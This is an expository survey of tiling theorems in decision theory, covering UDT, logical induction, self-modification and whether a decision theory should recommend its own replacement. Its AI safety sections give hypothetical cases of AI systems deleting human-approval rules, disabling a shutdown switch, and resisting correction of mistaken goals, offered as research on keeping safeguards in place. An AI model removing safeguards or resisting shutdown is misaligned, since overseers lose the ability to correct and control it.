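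Fairness can also fail when nobody is trying to punish anyone. Suppose a robot uses $1 worth of power each time it works out what to do, and almost none when it looks up a stored answer. It might do better to store its answers and remove the part of its program that calculates them, even if it would act the same way. Its utility depends on the power it uses to think as well as on its effective policy.

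A more common difficulty arises when other people can't tell what an agent would do. Diffractor mentions a bank that uses a brain scanner to lend only to people who would predictably repay. Suppose a borrower can turn a $1,000 loan into $1,300 before he owes $1,100. He makes $200 if he repays and $1,300 if he doesn't. If the scanner is perfect, the bank would refuse to lend to him if he would default, so a policy of repaying is worth $200 and a policy of defaulting is worth nothing. A borrower who follows UDT therefore repays and doesn't need a guarantee.

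Now suppose the bank has no scanner and lends only to people who pledge a car as security. The borrower's car is worth $1,500 to him, and he loses it if he defaults. He makes $200 by repaying the loan and loses $200 by defaulting. A UDT agent would pay up to $200 to arrange the pledge, even though it would have repaid a bank that could read its policy.

The better the bank is at predicting who will repay, the less the pledge is worth. Suppose that without a pledge it lends to 90% of people who would repay and to 10% of those who wouldn't. A policy of repaying is then worth 0.9 × 200 = $180, and a policy of defaulting is worth 0.1 × 1,300 = $130. The borrower is willing to repay without a pledge, but pledging the car would still be worth $20 to him because it would make the loan certain.

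The example shows that a UDT agent may still need outside commitments when others can't read its policy. Buying such a bond doesn't by itself show that UDT fails to tile, because a borrower who pledges his car changes what he stands to lose but goes on choosing by UDT.

Tiling fails if the bank asks for a change in the agent itself. Suppose the borrower is a computer program, and the bank will lend only if the program installs a module that forces it to repay. If the bank couldn't tell a real module from a fake, the program would do best to install a fake and default, gaining $1,300. A bank that foresaw this wouldn't lend. If the bank can recognise a real module but still can't tell what the program would do without one, the program gains $200 by installing a real module and nothing by installing a fake, even if it would have repaid with the fake. Policy Fairness therefore fails, and UDT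 1.1 strictly prefers to modify itself.

Fairness can fail even if the other party only makes predictions. Suppose that on tails Omega is 90% likely to recognise an agent that has installed the device, but only 60% likely to recognise one that would pay without it. Installing the device is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = $40, while paying without it is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = $25. The agent would therefore pay up to $15 for the device, even if it were certain that it would pay Omega without it.

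The commenter who thought that UDT probably isn't reflectively consistent made a related argument in the reply to *In defense of open-minded UDT*. An agent's earlier decision is a different decision from its later one, the commenter argued, so the two may be evidence about different things. Fine-Grained Fairness rules this out by requiring that installing the device be worth exactly as much as pretending to install it and then paying. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't answer the objection, and whether UDT tiles when the two decisions are evidence about different things remains open.

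## Does the result hold for agents that cannot compute everything?

The tiling theorems assume an agent with a coherent prior, which no real agent has. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeyed them fully would know every digit of pi before doing any arithmetic. A real agent can know the definition of pi and still be unsure whether some distant digit is even. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty, though the older term is logical uncertainty. It causes particular trouble for UDT because a UDT agent keeps judging by its earliest beliefs, which it forms before it has had time to think.

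### A digit of pi in place of a coin

Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An even digit counts as heads and an odd digit as tails, and the stakes stay the same. Five of the ten digits are even, so an agent that hasn't computed the digit gives "even" a probability of 0.5. A policy of paying is then worth $45, as it was with the coin. Omega now asks for the $10, so the agent learns that the digit is even.

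Theorists call this counterlogical mugging. Unlike the coin, which could have landed tails, this digit of pi is even in every possible world, so Omega pays out in none of them. An agent with a perfectly coherent prior gives "odd" a probability of zero from the start, so it values paying at −$10 and refuses, even though it follows UDT.

An agent that judges by what it believed before doing the arithmetic will pay. This is a good general policy, because if Omega plays the game on many different digits, about half will be odd and the agent will earn about $45 per game. But whether the agent pays depends on how much it had worked out when it formed its prior. If a partial calculation had already made it 95% sure that the digit was even, the expected value of paying would be 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −$4.50, and it would refuse. Two UDT agents with the same evidence about the world can therefore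 act differently because one had done more arithmetic.

### Logical induction

To analyse such an agent, theorists need an account of reasonable belief that doesn't require the agent to know all of mathematics. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability relies on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person would accept even though taking them all guarantees a loss. Demski and colleagues point out that the argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. A bookmaker who had computed more digits of pi could take money from a bettor who hadn't, without showing that the bettor was irrational.

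In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an alternative called logical induction. Their system, a logical inductor, works like a market in which a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A price of $0.50 for "this digit is even" represents a probability of 0.5. Each day the inductor sets prices for a finite but growing list of sentences, while a separate process proves theorems. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs. The only requirement is that the inductor set its prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

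Suppose the inductor priced "even" at $0.50 for a long series of digits, but a fast program could pick out in advance a set of those digits of which 60% were even. The program would gain an average of $0.10 on each share it bought, so the inductor would eventually have to raise those prices to about $0.60. If no fast program can find a pattern, the prices can stay near $0.50 until someone computes the digits.

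A logical inductor can also form sensible beliefs about its own future beliefs, which the agent in Theorem 3 has to do. But the guarantees apply only in the long run. An inductor can make any finite number of mistakes, and can even give a sentence a probability of 1 and later lower it.

### Early results for logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat proved an early tiling result for an agent that relies on a logical inductor. On every turn the agent chooses 0 or 1, and a computable formula assigns a utility to the infinite sequence of choices. The conditions on the formula make later choices matter less and less. The proof therefore rescales the stakes on each turn, since otherwise the agent rewriting itself would eventually stop mattering just because so little utility would be at stake.

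In the limit, the agent expects no gain from letting a rival program choose for a fixed number of turns, k. The rival chooses quickly and without consulting the inductor's prices. The main assumption is that the agent learns to value "I take an action" as highly as the particular action it will take. This must hold even if someone had tampered with up to k of its past choices.

The result covers only a fixed number of turns, k, because the proof extends the agent's trust one turn at a time, and each extension relies on another approximate equality between expected utilities. If k grew over time, new equalities would keep appearing, and there might never be a day on which all of them held closely enough.

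The result also doesn't cover most of the problems that led people to UDT. Utility depends only on the sequence of choices, so the agent can always calculate what a different choice would have earned with everything else unchanged. It therefore acts like a CDT agent and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It can't handle counterlogical mugging either. And it prefers its own choices to a rival's only if it could work out the rival's moves itself, which falls short of the Vingean principle.

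*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to avoid some of these limits by looking only one step ahead. On each turn, the agent chooses an action and a program to take over on the next turn. The essay argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will choose a successor that does the same, and so on forever, as long as it breaks ties in favour of such successors. The argument has four main assumptions:

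| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agreement between abstract and concrete value | The agent values "I take an action" exactly as highly as the particular action it will take. |
| Fairness | An action and a successor are worth the same whether the agent or some other policy selects them. |
| Strategy stealing | The agent can work out what a rival policy would do next, so it can do the same without becoming that policy. |
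| Conditional trust | On a given supposition, the agent's estimate of utility equals the estimate it now expects to make later on the same supposition. |

CDT does not meet the agreement requirement. Suppose an agent picks heads or tails and wins only if its choice differs from a perfect predictor's, so it loses every round. After each loss, a CDT agent sees that the other choice would have won, and it drifts towards choosing at random. It comes to expect a 50% chance of winning if it picks heads and a 50% chance if it picks tails, but no chance if it supposes only that it will pick one of them. An EDT agent expects to lose in all three cases, so its estimates agree.

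The essay calls conditional trust "emphatically false in general". Its author thought the assumption plausible when the later agent is certain to know whether the supposition is true, but became less confident in the discussion that followed. The proof also relies on exact equalities, which a logical inductor only approaches.

Another difficulty is that the proof fails for an agent that explores, which means sometimes trying an action it doesn't rank highest. But an agent that never explores has poor estimates of what its other actions would bring. To calculate an action's expected utility by conditioning, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the action. If that probability is 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the number being divided changes the result by 0.5, which is half the range when utilities run from 0 to 1.

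This agent follows EDT, and the essay leaves open what it would do in Parfit's hitchhiker.

### Judging by beliefs formed too early

A UDT agent that used a logical inductor would have to take the prices from some early day as its prior. Demski and colleagues call this prior "terrible" because an inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so a commitment that looks good by those prices may be worthless.

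Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure, for no good reason, that 1,001 is prime. It is later offered a bet that wins $40 if 1,001 is prime and loses $60 if it isn't. By its starting beliefs, the bet is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = $30. Before deciding, the agent calculates that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. An updateful agent would now decline the bet.

Whether a UDT agent declines depends on what its starting beliefs imply about its own later arithmetic. Suppose they give a 90% chance that the calculation will report factors if 1,001 isn't prime, and a 1% chance that it will do so by mistake if 1,001 is prime. A policy of betting even after seeing factors then adds

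0.9 × 0.01 × 40 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = −$5.04

to the agent's expected payoff, so it declines. But suppose its starting beliefs put the chance of a mistaken report at 30%. The same policy then adds

0.9 × 0.3 × 40 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = $5.40

and the agent takes a bet that it is sure to lose. Its starting belief that 1,001 is prime was equally wrong in both cases. The difference is that in one of them it also had too little faith in its own arithmetic.

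Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its thinking as it treats the demonstration flips in the game with the biased coin. It should act as if it had updated on them unless it has a good reason not to, as it does in counterlogical mugging. This would limit the harm from a bad prior. The underlying problem, as LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* puts it, is that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and theorists disagree about how much an agent should learn before it stops updating. Even Demski and colleagues' more modest proposal faces a technical obstacle, because there is no settled account of what an agent observes when it only thinks for longer.

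### What an agent observes when it thinks

An agent can list a response to each of the two results of a coin toss, but it can't as easily list the possible results of its own thinking. It might spend an hour on a problem without proving anything, yet become more doubtful about one logical sentence and more confident about another. A list of the facts it has learned would leave these changes out.

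Demski and colleagues therefore replace the observation with the agent's full list of beliefs. A policy then assigns an action to every belief state the agent might reach. In counterlogical mugging, for example, the policy would assign one action to a state where the agent is sure the digit is even, and perhaps another to a state where the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the digit being even.

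UDT weights the result of each response by the prior probability of the observation, so the agent now needs probabilities for whole belief states. A logical inductor doesn't provide them. Suppose it assigns probabilities to a million sentences today. A sentence that states tomorrow's probabilities for all of them has to mention every one, so it is longer than any of them and has no probability. Adding more sentences each day doesn't help, because the sentence needed to describe their probabilities also gets longer.

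Soto and Demski worked on a related problem in 2023, adding conditions to logical induction so they could define a version of UDT. According to Demski and colleagues, this version was "not a very good one", and the work didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

### Bayesian logical induction

Eisenstat proposed a remedy in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. His Bayesian logical induction starts with an ordinary logical inductor that already obeys the basic laws of probability, such as giving a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. He calls a sentence "small" on a given day if the inductor has a real price for it, and "large" otherwise. A sentence that describes all of tomorrow's prices is large.

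The construction leaves the prices of small sentences alone, apart from some rounding that keeps the number of possible price lists finite. It then chooses prices for large sentences by two main rules:

1. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, it gives every sentence φ the probability that φ has in Q. If it supposes something about the lists on several future days, it uses the latest one.
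2. Today's probability for φ is the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, with each possible list weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is.

In symbols, where Pₙ is the agent's probability on day n:

Pₙ(φ) = sum over Q of Pₙ(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q[φ]

For example, an agent might think there is a 25% chance that tomorrow it will be 80% sure the digit is even, and a 75% chance that it will be 40% sure. Today's probability must then be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the agent is 80% sure tomorrow, it has made an ordinary Bayesian update on the fact that its list of probabilities is the one containing 0.8. The result of thinking can therefore serve as an observation, and UDT can assign a response to it.

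These changes don't let the traders exploit the prices, provided that the rounding becomes finer quickly enough, the number of small sentences grows fast enough, and the agent's theorem-proving process eventually proves what each day's price list is.

Unfortunately, the rules also allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. Today's probability then trivially equals the average of tomorrow's, but whenever the agent changes its mind, it updates on something it gave a probability of zero. Its beliefs about small sentences would probably conflict with this certainty, because it has seen its prices change many times. UDT also needs the agent to weigh what it should do after changing its mind, and this agent has no sensible way to do that. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete and that large sentences need further constraints.

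They suggest two requirements. The first is that the agent's expectation of A + B should equal its expectation of A plus its expectation of B, even when it can't calculate either quantity. The second, which Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes something of every case should believe it of each particular case. If it is 95% sure that paying Omega costs $10 whatever belief state it is in, it should be at least as sure of this for one particular state, even if a description of that state would fill a library. This matters because UDT has to evaluate suppositions such as "in belief state Q, I pay", which are also long because they include a description of Q.

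Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to agents with limited computing power and prove more realistic tiling results, though they expect those results to be "still woefully unrealistic".

### Actions that might disrupt the agent

Demski's *Communication & Trust* models an agent whose every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. The paper grew out of a conference talk on tiling. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems through "communication" between instances of UDT. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version. He also tried using Claude 4, an AI model from Anthropic, to help with the details.

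Suppose a robot can reach a switch by two routes, and thinks a magnet on the shorter one has a 2% chance of scrambling its later reasoning. If its later choice will be worth $45 when it reasons properly and nothing otherwise, the risk has an expected cost of 0.02 × $45 = $0.90. The robot should take the longer route unless that route costs over $0.90 more. It therefore has a reason to protect its later reasoning even though neither route is designed to modify it. A robot that expected its later self to choose badly might prefer to walk past the magnet.

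This is closer to how physical machines work, since a machine can damage itself by accident and an attempted modification can fail. It doesn't remove computational uncertainty, because a robot with intact circuits can still be unsure of a digit of pi.

### Losing the wish to self-modify

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to remove the need for unlimited computing power by letting the agent learn. The essay names no author and shows no sign of peer review, so its theorems are best treated as unverified. It starts from Theorem 3, in which Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later response will be. In the essay's version, the agent can be wrong about this at first and correct its estimates over many rounds.

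It uses a type of agent from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023). This agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. In the long run, it expects at least as much reward as any hypothesis can reliably deliver, and on average it receives at least as much as it expects. If the agent is choosing pairs of responses, the average value of the pairs it chooses should therefore approach the value of the best pair.

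The essay's main claim is that the advantage the agent sees in self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. The advantage in each round is how much more the agent values a self-modification than its best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good.

An average can tend to zero even if the agent never stops being tempted. Suppose a device looks $0.90 better than the alternative on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no better on other rounds. The average temptation is $0.09 over the first 100 rounds and $0.009 over the first 10,000, but there is always another tempting round to come. If the device is permanent, the agent only has to install it once. The claim is therefore weaker than a guarantee that the agent will not rewrite itself.

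The main theorem keeps Theorem 3's limit of one forced response per modification and its fairness assumption. It adds several others:

| Added assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accurate learning | The agent's probabilities for events that matter to its decision match how often they occur, and its estimates of value approach the true values. |
| Branch independence | The agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. |
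| A dominant action | One of the actions open to the agent now is best whatever it does after the other observation. |
| Action-Coordination Honesty | The action with the highest true value now is not self-modifying. |

The essay uses a small example to show why it needs branch independence. Action A is worth 0.9 if the agent's other response is X and 0.2 if it is Y. Action B is worth 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. A is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent responds with Y whenever it chooses A, and with X whenever it chooses B, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8. Newcomb's problem has a similar structure.

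Branch independence therefore excludes the correlations that can help a UDT 1.0 agent coordinate its responses. The theorem also doesn't cover the button game, which has no dominant action.

The assumption of Action-Coordination Honesty is a more serious weakness, because it comes close to stating the conclusion for the true values of actions. If the truly best action is never a self-modification, an agent with accurate estimates has no reason to modify itself. The theorem mainly adds that the agent's estimates will approach those values.

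The essay proposes two ways to do without branch independence. The first is to assume that the action the agent actually takes is best whatever its other response would be, which the essay says the agent can check for itself. The second is to make the agent explore, which supposedly removes the need for any assumption about how its responses combine. Exploration would then help the argument, even though it broke the proof in *Probabilistic Tiling*.

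It is also unclear how updateless this agent is. On each round, it evaluates its whole policy using that round's prices. Once it can tell from those prices whether a digit of pi is even, it gives the other possibility almost no weight, so it would apparently refuse to pay Omega in counterlogical mugging. Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't explain how an agent can improve its early beliefs and still honour the commitments that made sense before it did the arithmetic.

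### Rivals, forgetting and untried rewrites

To respect the Vingean principle, a realistic theorem would also have to cover rivals that the agent can't simulate. It would have to allow for forgetting too. An agent normally has good reason to defer to its later self, which will know everything it knows now and more. But if the later self has discarded some of that information, its opinion may be worse than the agent's current one. The agent also gets no direct feedback on rewrites it never carries out, so it may keep overestimating one of them no matter how long it learns.

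Demski has since given lower priority to perfecting decision theory and now models trust in the updateful case, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his project for an AI safety mentoring programme. He wants a model somewhat closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. It has two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI, and he asks when one should trust the other.

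## Why do researchers want a decision theory to tile?

Demski and colleagues work on tiling theorems mainly for AI safety, because a machine that can rewrite itself may not stay the way its designers made it. They also think something is wrong with a decision theory that fails to tile, whether or not anyone builds a machine that follows it. They admit that the theorems are still far from being of much practical use.

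### Keeping a safeguard in place

Suppose a company builds a trading program whose only goal is profit, and adds a rule that it must ask a person before any trade above $1 million. The delays cost $2,000 a day. If the program can edit its own code, it will delete the rule unless it expects the person's advice to save at least that much. The engineers may have proved that the program obeys the rule, but their proof applies only to the code they wrote, which the program may soon replace.

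Demski and colleagues therefore want designers to show that a capable AI system has no motive to remove its safeguards, either by editing itself or by manipulating people. Demski wrote in 2024 that if a system would remove its safety constraints if it could, its designers are effectively in a fight with it and have to make sure it never gets the chance. He would want safeguards that preserve themselves even in a system that isn't supposed to modify itself, since its designers may be wrong to think they have ruled out self-modification.

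Engineers may rely on the system's decision theory to predict what the system will do. Suppose they have shown that the trading program is safe if it follows CDT. If the program expects to deal with firms that can read its code, it may replace CDT with something else, and the engineers' safety argument would then no longer apply.

A property can also disappear without the agent having any motive to remove it. For example, a "satisficer" accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, such as 50. It will approve another satisficer as its successor if it expects that successor to reach 50, but it will also approve a utility maximiser that it expects to reach 90. Designers who made an AI system a satisficer to limit its ambitions therefore couldn't count on its successors being satisficers too.

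### A test of rationality

Demski and colleagues call a decision theory that recommends switching to another theory "in some sense inconsistent". Before the scan in Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT recommends that an agent rewrite itself to take one box, so following CDT is the worse option by CDT's own standard. The criticism doesn't depend on the standards of EDT or UDT, so a supporter of CDT can't dismiss it by rejecting those theories. Some philosophers reply that a theory can be right about which act to choose even if it would be better not to follow it.

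Demski also values tiling as a test because it rules out most existing decision theories, including some that might otherwise seem good. CDT, EDT and UDT 1.0 all fail it. He hopes a theory that passes could guide real decisions, including decisions about the risks from AI. For example, it might change what people should expect when powerful AI systems try to coordinate with each other.

How much the test rules out depends on which problems the agent might face. If nobody can predict the agent or read its code, a CDT agent may have no reason to rewrite itself, so CDT passes. If the problems aren't fair, any theory can fail. Researchers who use tiling to choose between theories therefore have to agree on a set of problems that is fair but still includes predictors. A defender of CDT can argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't belong in the set, because the predictor rewards agents for being irrational.

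### Trust between people and machines

The definition of trust doesn't require the trustor and the trustee to be the same agent. Demski and colleagues list four areas where tiling theorems might apply:

| Trustor | Trustee | What a theorem might explain |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Its later self or its successor | When the system will keep its safety properties |
| Any agent | Its later self | What rational choice requires |
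| People | An AI system | When people can justifiably trust the system's decisions |
| An AI system | People | When the system will leave people free to act, even if they want to change it |

Demski and colleagues suggest that people's trust in AI systems may matter even more than the systems' trust in themselves. A theorem about self-trust could help preserve a safety property, but designers first need to know which properties are worth preserving. Demski and colleagues would ask whether people who built an AI system to a given design would later have reason to wish they had built it differently.

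The last row concerns corrigibility. A corrigible AI system doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down, and it doesn't manipulate them into doing so. In terms of trust, it has no preference for changing what they decide.

Suppose an AI system is 90% sure that its current task is worth 100 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the task is doing harm worth −500. Its supervisor is about to decide whether to shut it down, which would make the task worth 0. If the system disables the switch, it expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If it leaves the switch alone and the supervisor makes the right decision with probability r, it expects

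0.9 × r × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − r) × 500 = 140r − 50

This is more than 40 when r is above 9/14, or about 64%, so the system defers to a reasonably competent supervisor. But if it were certain that the task was worth 100, it would expect 100 from disabling the switch and 100r from leaving it alone, so it would disable the switch unless it was also certain that she would let it continue. Its certainty about the task's value might come from a mistake in its goals, and she would need the switch most in that case.

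Demski started with self-trust because it is the simplest case, though he considers even that difficult. In his project description for MATS, he argues that a proposed safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. Testing alone is less reliable for intelligent systems than for other machines, because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that has held in every test, and may do so deliberately.

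However, results about self-trust may not apply to people's trust in AI. Theorem 3 assumes that the agent is certain its later self will follow UDT 1.0 and that both use the same prior and utility function. A person can't assume any of this about an AI system. Demski can imagine researchers solving the self-trust problem completely without learning much about when people should trust AI. He wants to extend the theory to agents that are unsure of their own values, to groups of people who want different things, and to people and machines that use different concepts.

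### Three ways to value the future

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self pursues them too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this argument and showed that it works only for agents that value the future in a particular way.

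On each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and also the policy or utility function it will use on the next step. The value of this choice has the form

E(u + γ × value of what follows)

Here u is the utility of the current step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight is multiplied at each later step. The formula doesn't specify which utility function the agent uses to judge later steps, or whether the agent accounts for how a rewrite would change its later actions.

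Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead, which replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose it has ten games left, each worth 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. It expects to win six if it keeps trying and none if it stops caring about chess. Ignoring the discount γ, the three types of agent would compare the options like this:

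| Type of agent | How it values later games | Value of the rewrite | Value of staying the same | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have by then | 10 | 6 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, allowing for how the rewrite would change its play | 0 | 6 | Stays the same |

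The hedonistic agent wants its future self to be satisfied, no matter what satisfies it. After the rewrite, it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and people may struggle to stop it.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes to itself because it overlooks how they would affect its later actions. It might therefore damage itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover of this type could drive into a rock and break its computer because it didn't consider how the damage would affect its later driving.

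Only the realistic agent is content to keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true for an ignorant agent, which might follow a different optimal policy that does. The newer theorem covers all of a realistic agent's optimal policies, so it holds whichever one the agent follows.

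The realistic agent updates on its observations, but unlike the CDT and EDT agents in earlier examples, it does not want to bind itself. This is because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations can depend on its ordinary actions but not on how it has modified itself. Their model therefore excludes a driver who reads the hitchhiker's face and responds to his policy. The constant discount factor γ also prevents the preference reversals that Strotz described. If we added a predictor that would soon inspect the agent's code, the agent would foresee the inspection and have a reason to change how it chooses, although it would still want to win at chess.

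Keeping the same goals has drawbacks too, because an agent that preserves its safeguards may also preserve its designers' mistakes. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what they wanted, it will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

### The tiling argument for UDT

Supporters of UDT often argue from tiling to a conclusion about which agent to build. Their argument can be set out like this:

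1. An updateful agent that can rewrite itself, and expects problems such as counterfactual mugging, will rewrite itself to act like a UDT agent from then on.
2. A UDT agent has no motive to rewrite itself to act differently.
3. If one kind of agent would turn itself into another kind, and the second kind would stay as it is, designers should build the second kind from the start.
4. Designers should therefore build a UDT agent.

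Theorems 1 to 3 support the second premise, but only under their assumptions about fairness, coordination and self-knowledge. The first premise is roughly right, but only because it includes the words "from then on", since son-of-CDT still refuses to pay Omega if the scan came before the rewrite.

This qualification causes trouble for the third premise. If designers should build whatever a CDT agent would turn itself into, they should build son-of-CDT. If the starting agent uses EDT instead, they should build a successor that has already updated on whatever that agent knew when it rewrote itself. Neither successor is UDT, so the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise.

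One way to fill the gap is to imagine the rewrite happening earlier and earlier. Suppose an EDT agent could rewrite itself before it had observed anything. It would choose the policy for its successor by

argmax over π ∈ Π of Eₚ(u | the successor follows π)

If the successor's policy is evidence for the same things as the agent's own policy would be, this gives the same answer as UDT 1.1. The EDT version of the argument therefore leads to UDT if the rewrite comes early enough. The CDT version may not, because a predictor could have studied the designers' plans before anyone switched the agent on. A CDT agent would treat that prediction as out of its control even if it rewrote itself in its first second.

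Even if an updateful agent will improve itself, it can still matter which agent the designers build, because they may understand the original much better than its successor. Designers who trust the agent's decisions should presumably trust its decision to rewrite itself, and those who don't have a problem whatever it does. But to predict what the system will do in a year, they would have to work out what it will turn into and then how the result will behave. This is a reason to build the final version directly, though it supports building son-of-CDT as much as UDT.

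### Bad agents can tile too

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, points out that agents with very different goals would all choose to keep them. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows he would kill people if he took it. An AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

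An AI system that is bad at physics will probably correct this as it improves itself, since better physics helps with almost any goal. It won't correct a desire for paperclips, because it doesn't regard that desire as a fault. Yudkowsky thinks a bad decision theory is like the desire for paperclips in this respect. Son-of-CDT and UDT both seem reflectively consistent, but in different ways, so designers can't rely on an AI system with a bad decision theory to replace it with a good one. He adds that an agent will also want its copies to have the same prior, or one updated from it, so a strange prior may last as long as a bad decision theory.

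Yudkowsky sees this as a reason to study decision theory rather than computer vision, since a sufficiently advanced AI system could correct flaws in its own vision. The same point makes the choice of decision theory more important, but it also means that designers can't use stability to decide which theory to choose.

An agent can tile without being useful. For example, an agent that gets a utility of 1 for every day its code stays the same, and cares about nothing else, strictly prefers to avoid every rewrite. This makes it even more stable than a UDT agent, which is indifferent to harmless changes. An agent that gives every outcome a utility of 0 also tiles, even if it follows CDT, because it never prefers one outcome to another.

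A stable agent can also keep losing to the same opponent. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose a CDT agent is the proposer. Months ago, its opponent read its code, foresaw that it and every successor it chose would give in to a demand fixed in advance, and resolved to refuse anything below $9.99. The CDT agent thinks that rewriting itself can't affect a resolution already made, so it builds a successor that offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. That successor will build another that does the same.

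If the agent's policy had been to offer no more than $5, an opponent who foresaw this would have done better to settle for $5. A UDT agent takes this into account and refuses to offer more, provided its prior gives enough weight to opponents who would adjust their demands. But son-of-CDT has no motive to become such an agent.

### Tiling as a filter

Defenders of tiling can accept all these examples, because they needn't claim that every agent that tiles is good. Demski presents the requirement as a filter. He thinks a design is flawed if an agent would rewrite itself to abandon it, but a design that passes may have other faults. The paperclip maker and the agent that values only its own permanence both have bad goals. A decision theory isn't meant to correct those goals, since it tells an agent how to pursue whatever goals it has.

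Son-of-CDT is harder to dismiss, because it may have good goals and still pass. Its critics need another objection, such as the money it loses in the ultimatum game. A defender of CDT can answer that nothing the agent did after its opponent's resolution could have caused a better offer to be accepted. The two sides are then back to their original disagreement about whether an agent should consider only what its acts cause.

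Critics can also object that son-of-CDT depends on the arbitrary date of the rewrite, and tiling doesn't favour one date over another. UDT has no such date, but it depends on a prior, and two UDT agents with different priors can both tile while disagreeing about whether to pay Omega. Designers may also know things that an agent's prior leaves out, and so may not want it to keep judging by that prior.

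The filter may also reject designs that would work well in practice. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent needs to explore to avoid getting stuck with false beliefs about the world. A simple way to make it explore is to have it act at random on a small share of its turns. But random actions usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. A designer could look for a kind of exploration that the agent would want to keep, or prevent the agent from editing the code that makes it explore.

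## Is a decision theory refuted if it recommends its own replacement?

Demski and colleagues count it against CDT that it recommends its own replacement. Some philosophers reply that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

### Why a true theory might advise against itself

The best-known version of this reply is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He discusses the self-interest theory, which gives each person the one ultimate aim that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aim it gives them achieve it less well as a result.

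His example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. The desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If she cared much less about her books, she would stop overworking, but she would find writing boring, which would be even worse for her. So if happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate is better off with a desire that often leads her to do what is worse for her.

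According to the self-interest theory, it is irrational for Kate to overwork, and the most rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. But Parfit denies that the theory tells her to have this disposition. The theory tells her to make her life go well, and being rational is only a means to that. If she could choose her desires, it would tell her to keep the desire that leads her to overwork. Parfit concludes that the theory does not fail by its own standard, because the harm would come from a disposition that the theory tells her to avoid.

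A supporter of CDT can say the same about Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends that an agent rewrite itself before the scan rather than remain a two-boxer. The rewritten agent later leaves $1,000 behind, which is still a mistake by CDT's standards.

### The right act and the right kind of agent

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) also separates the evaluation of acts from the evaluation of agents. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a close relative of UDT in which an agent considers what would follow if its decision algorithm had one output rather than another.

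MacAskill compares decision theory to chess. A player wins by checkmate, but one who thinks about nothing else will probably lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. So a standard for judging results can differ from a good procedure for achieving them. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. When supporters of FDT argue that agents who follow it get more utility, they are recommending a procedure, so MacAskill finds it odd to present the three theories as rivals.

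He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. The best procedure depends on the world, and in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would do better. Real people can't carry out the calculations these theories require, so they do better with rules of thumb.

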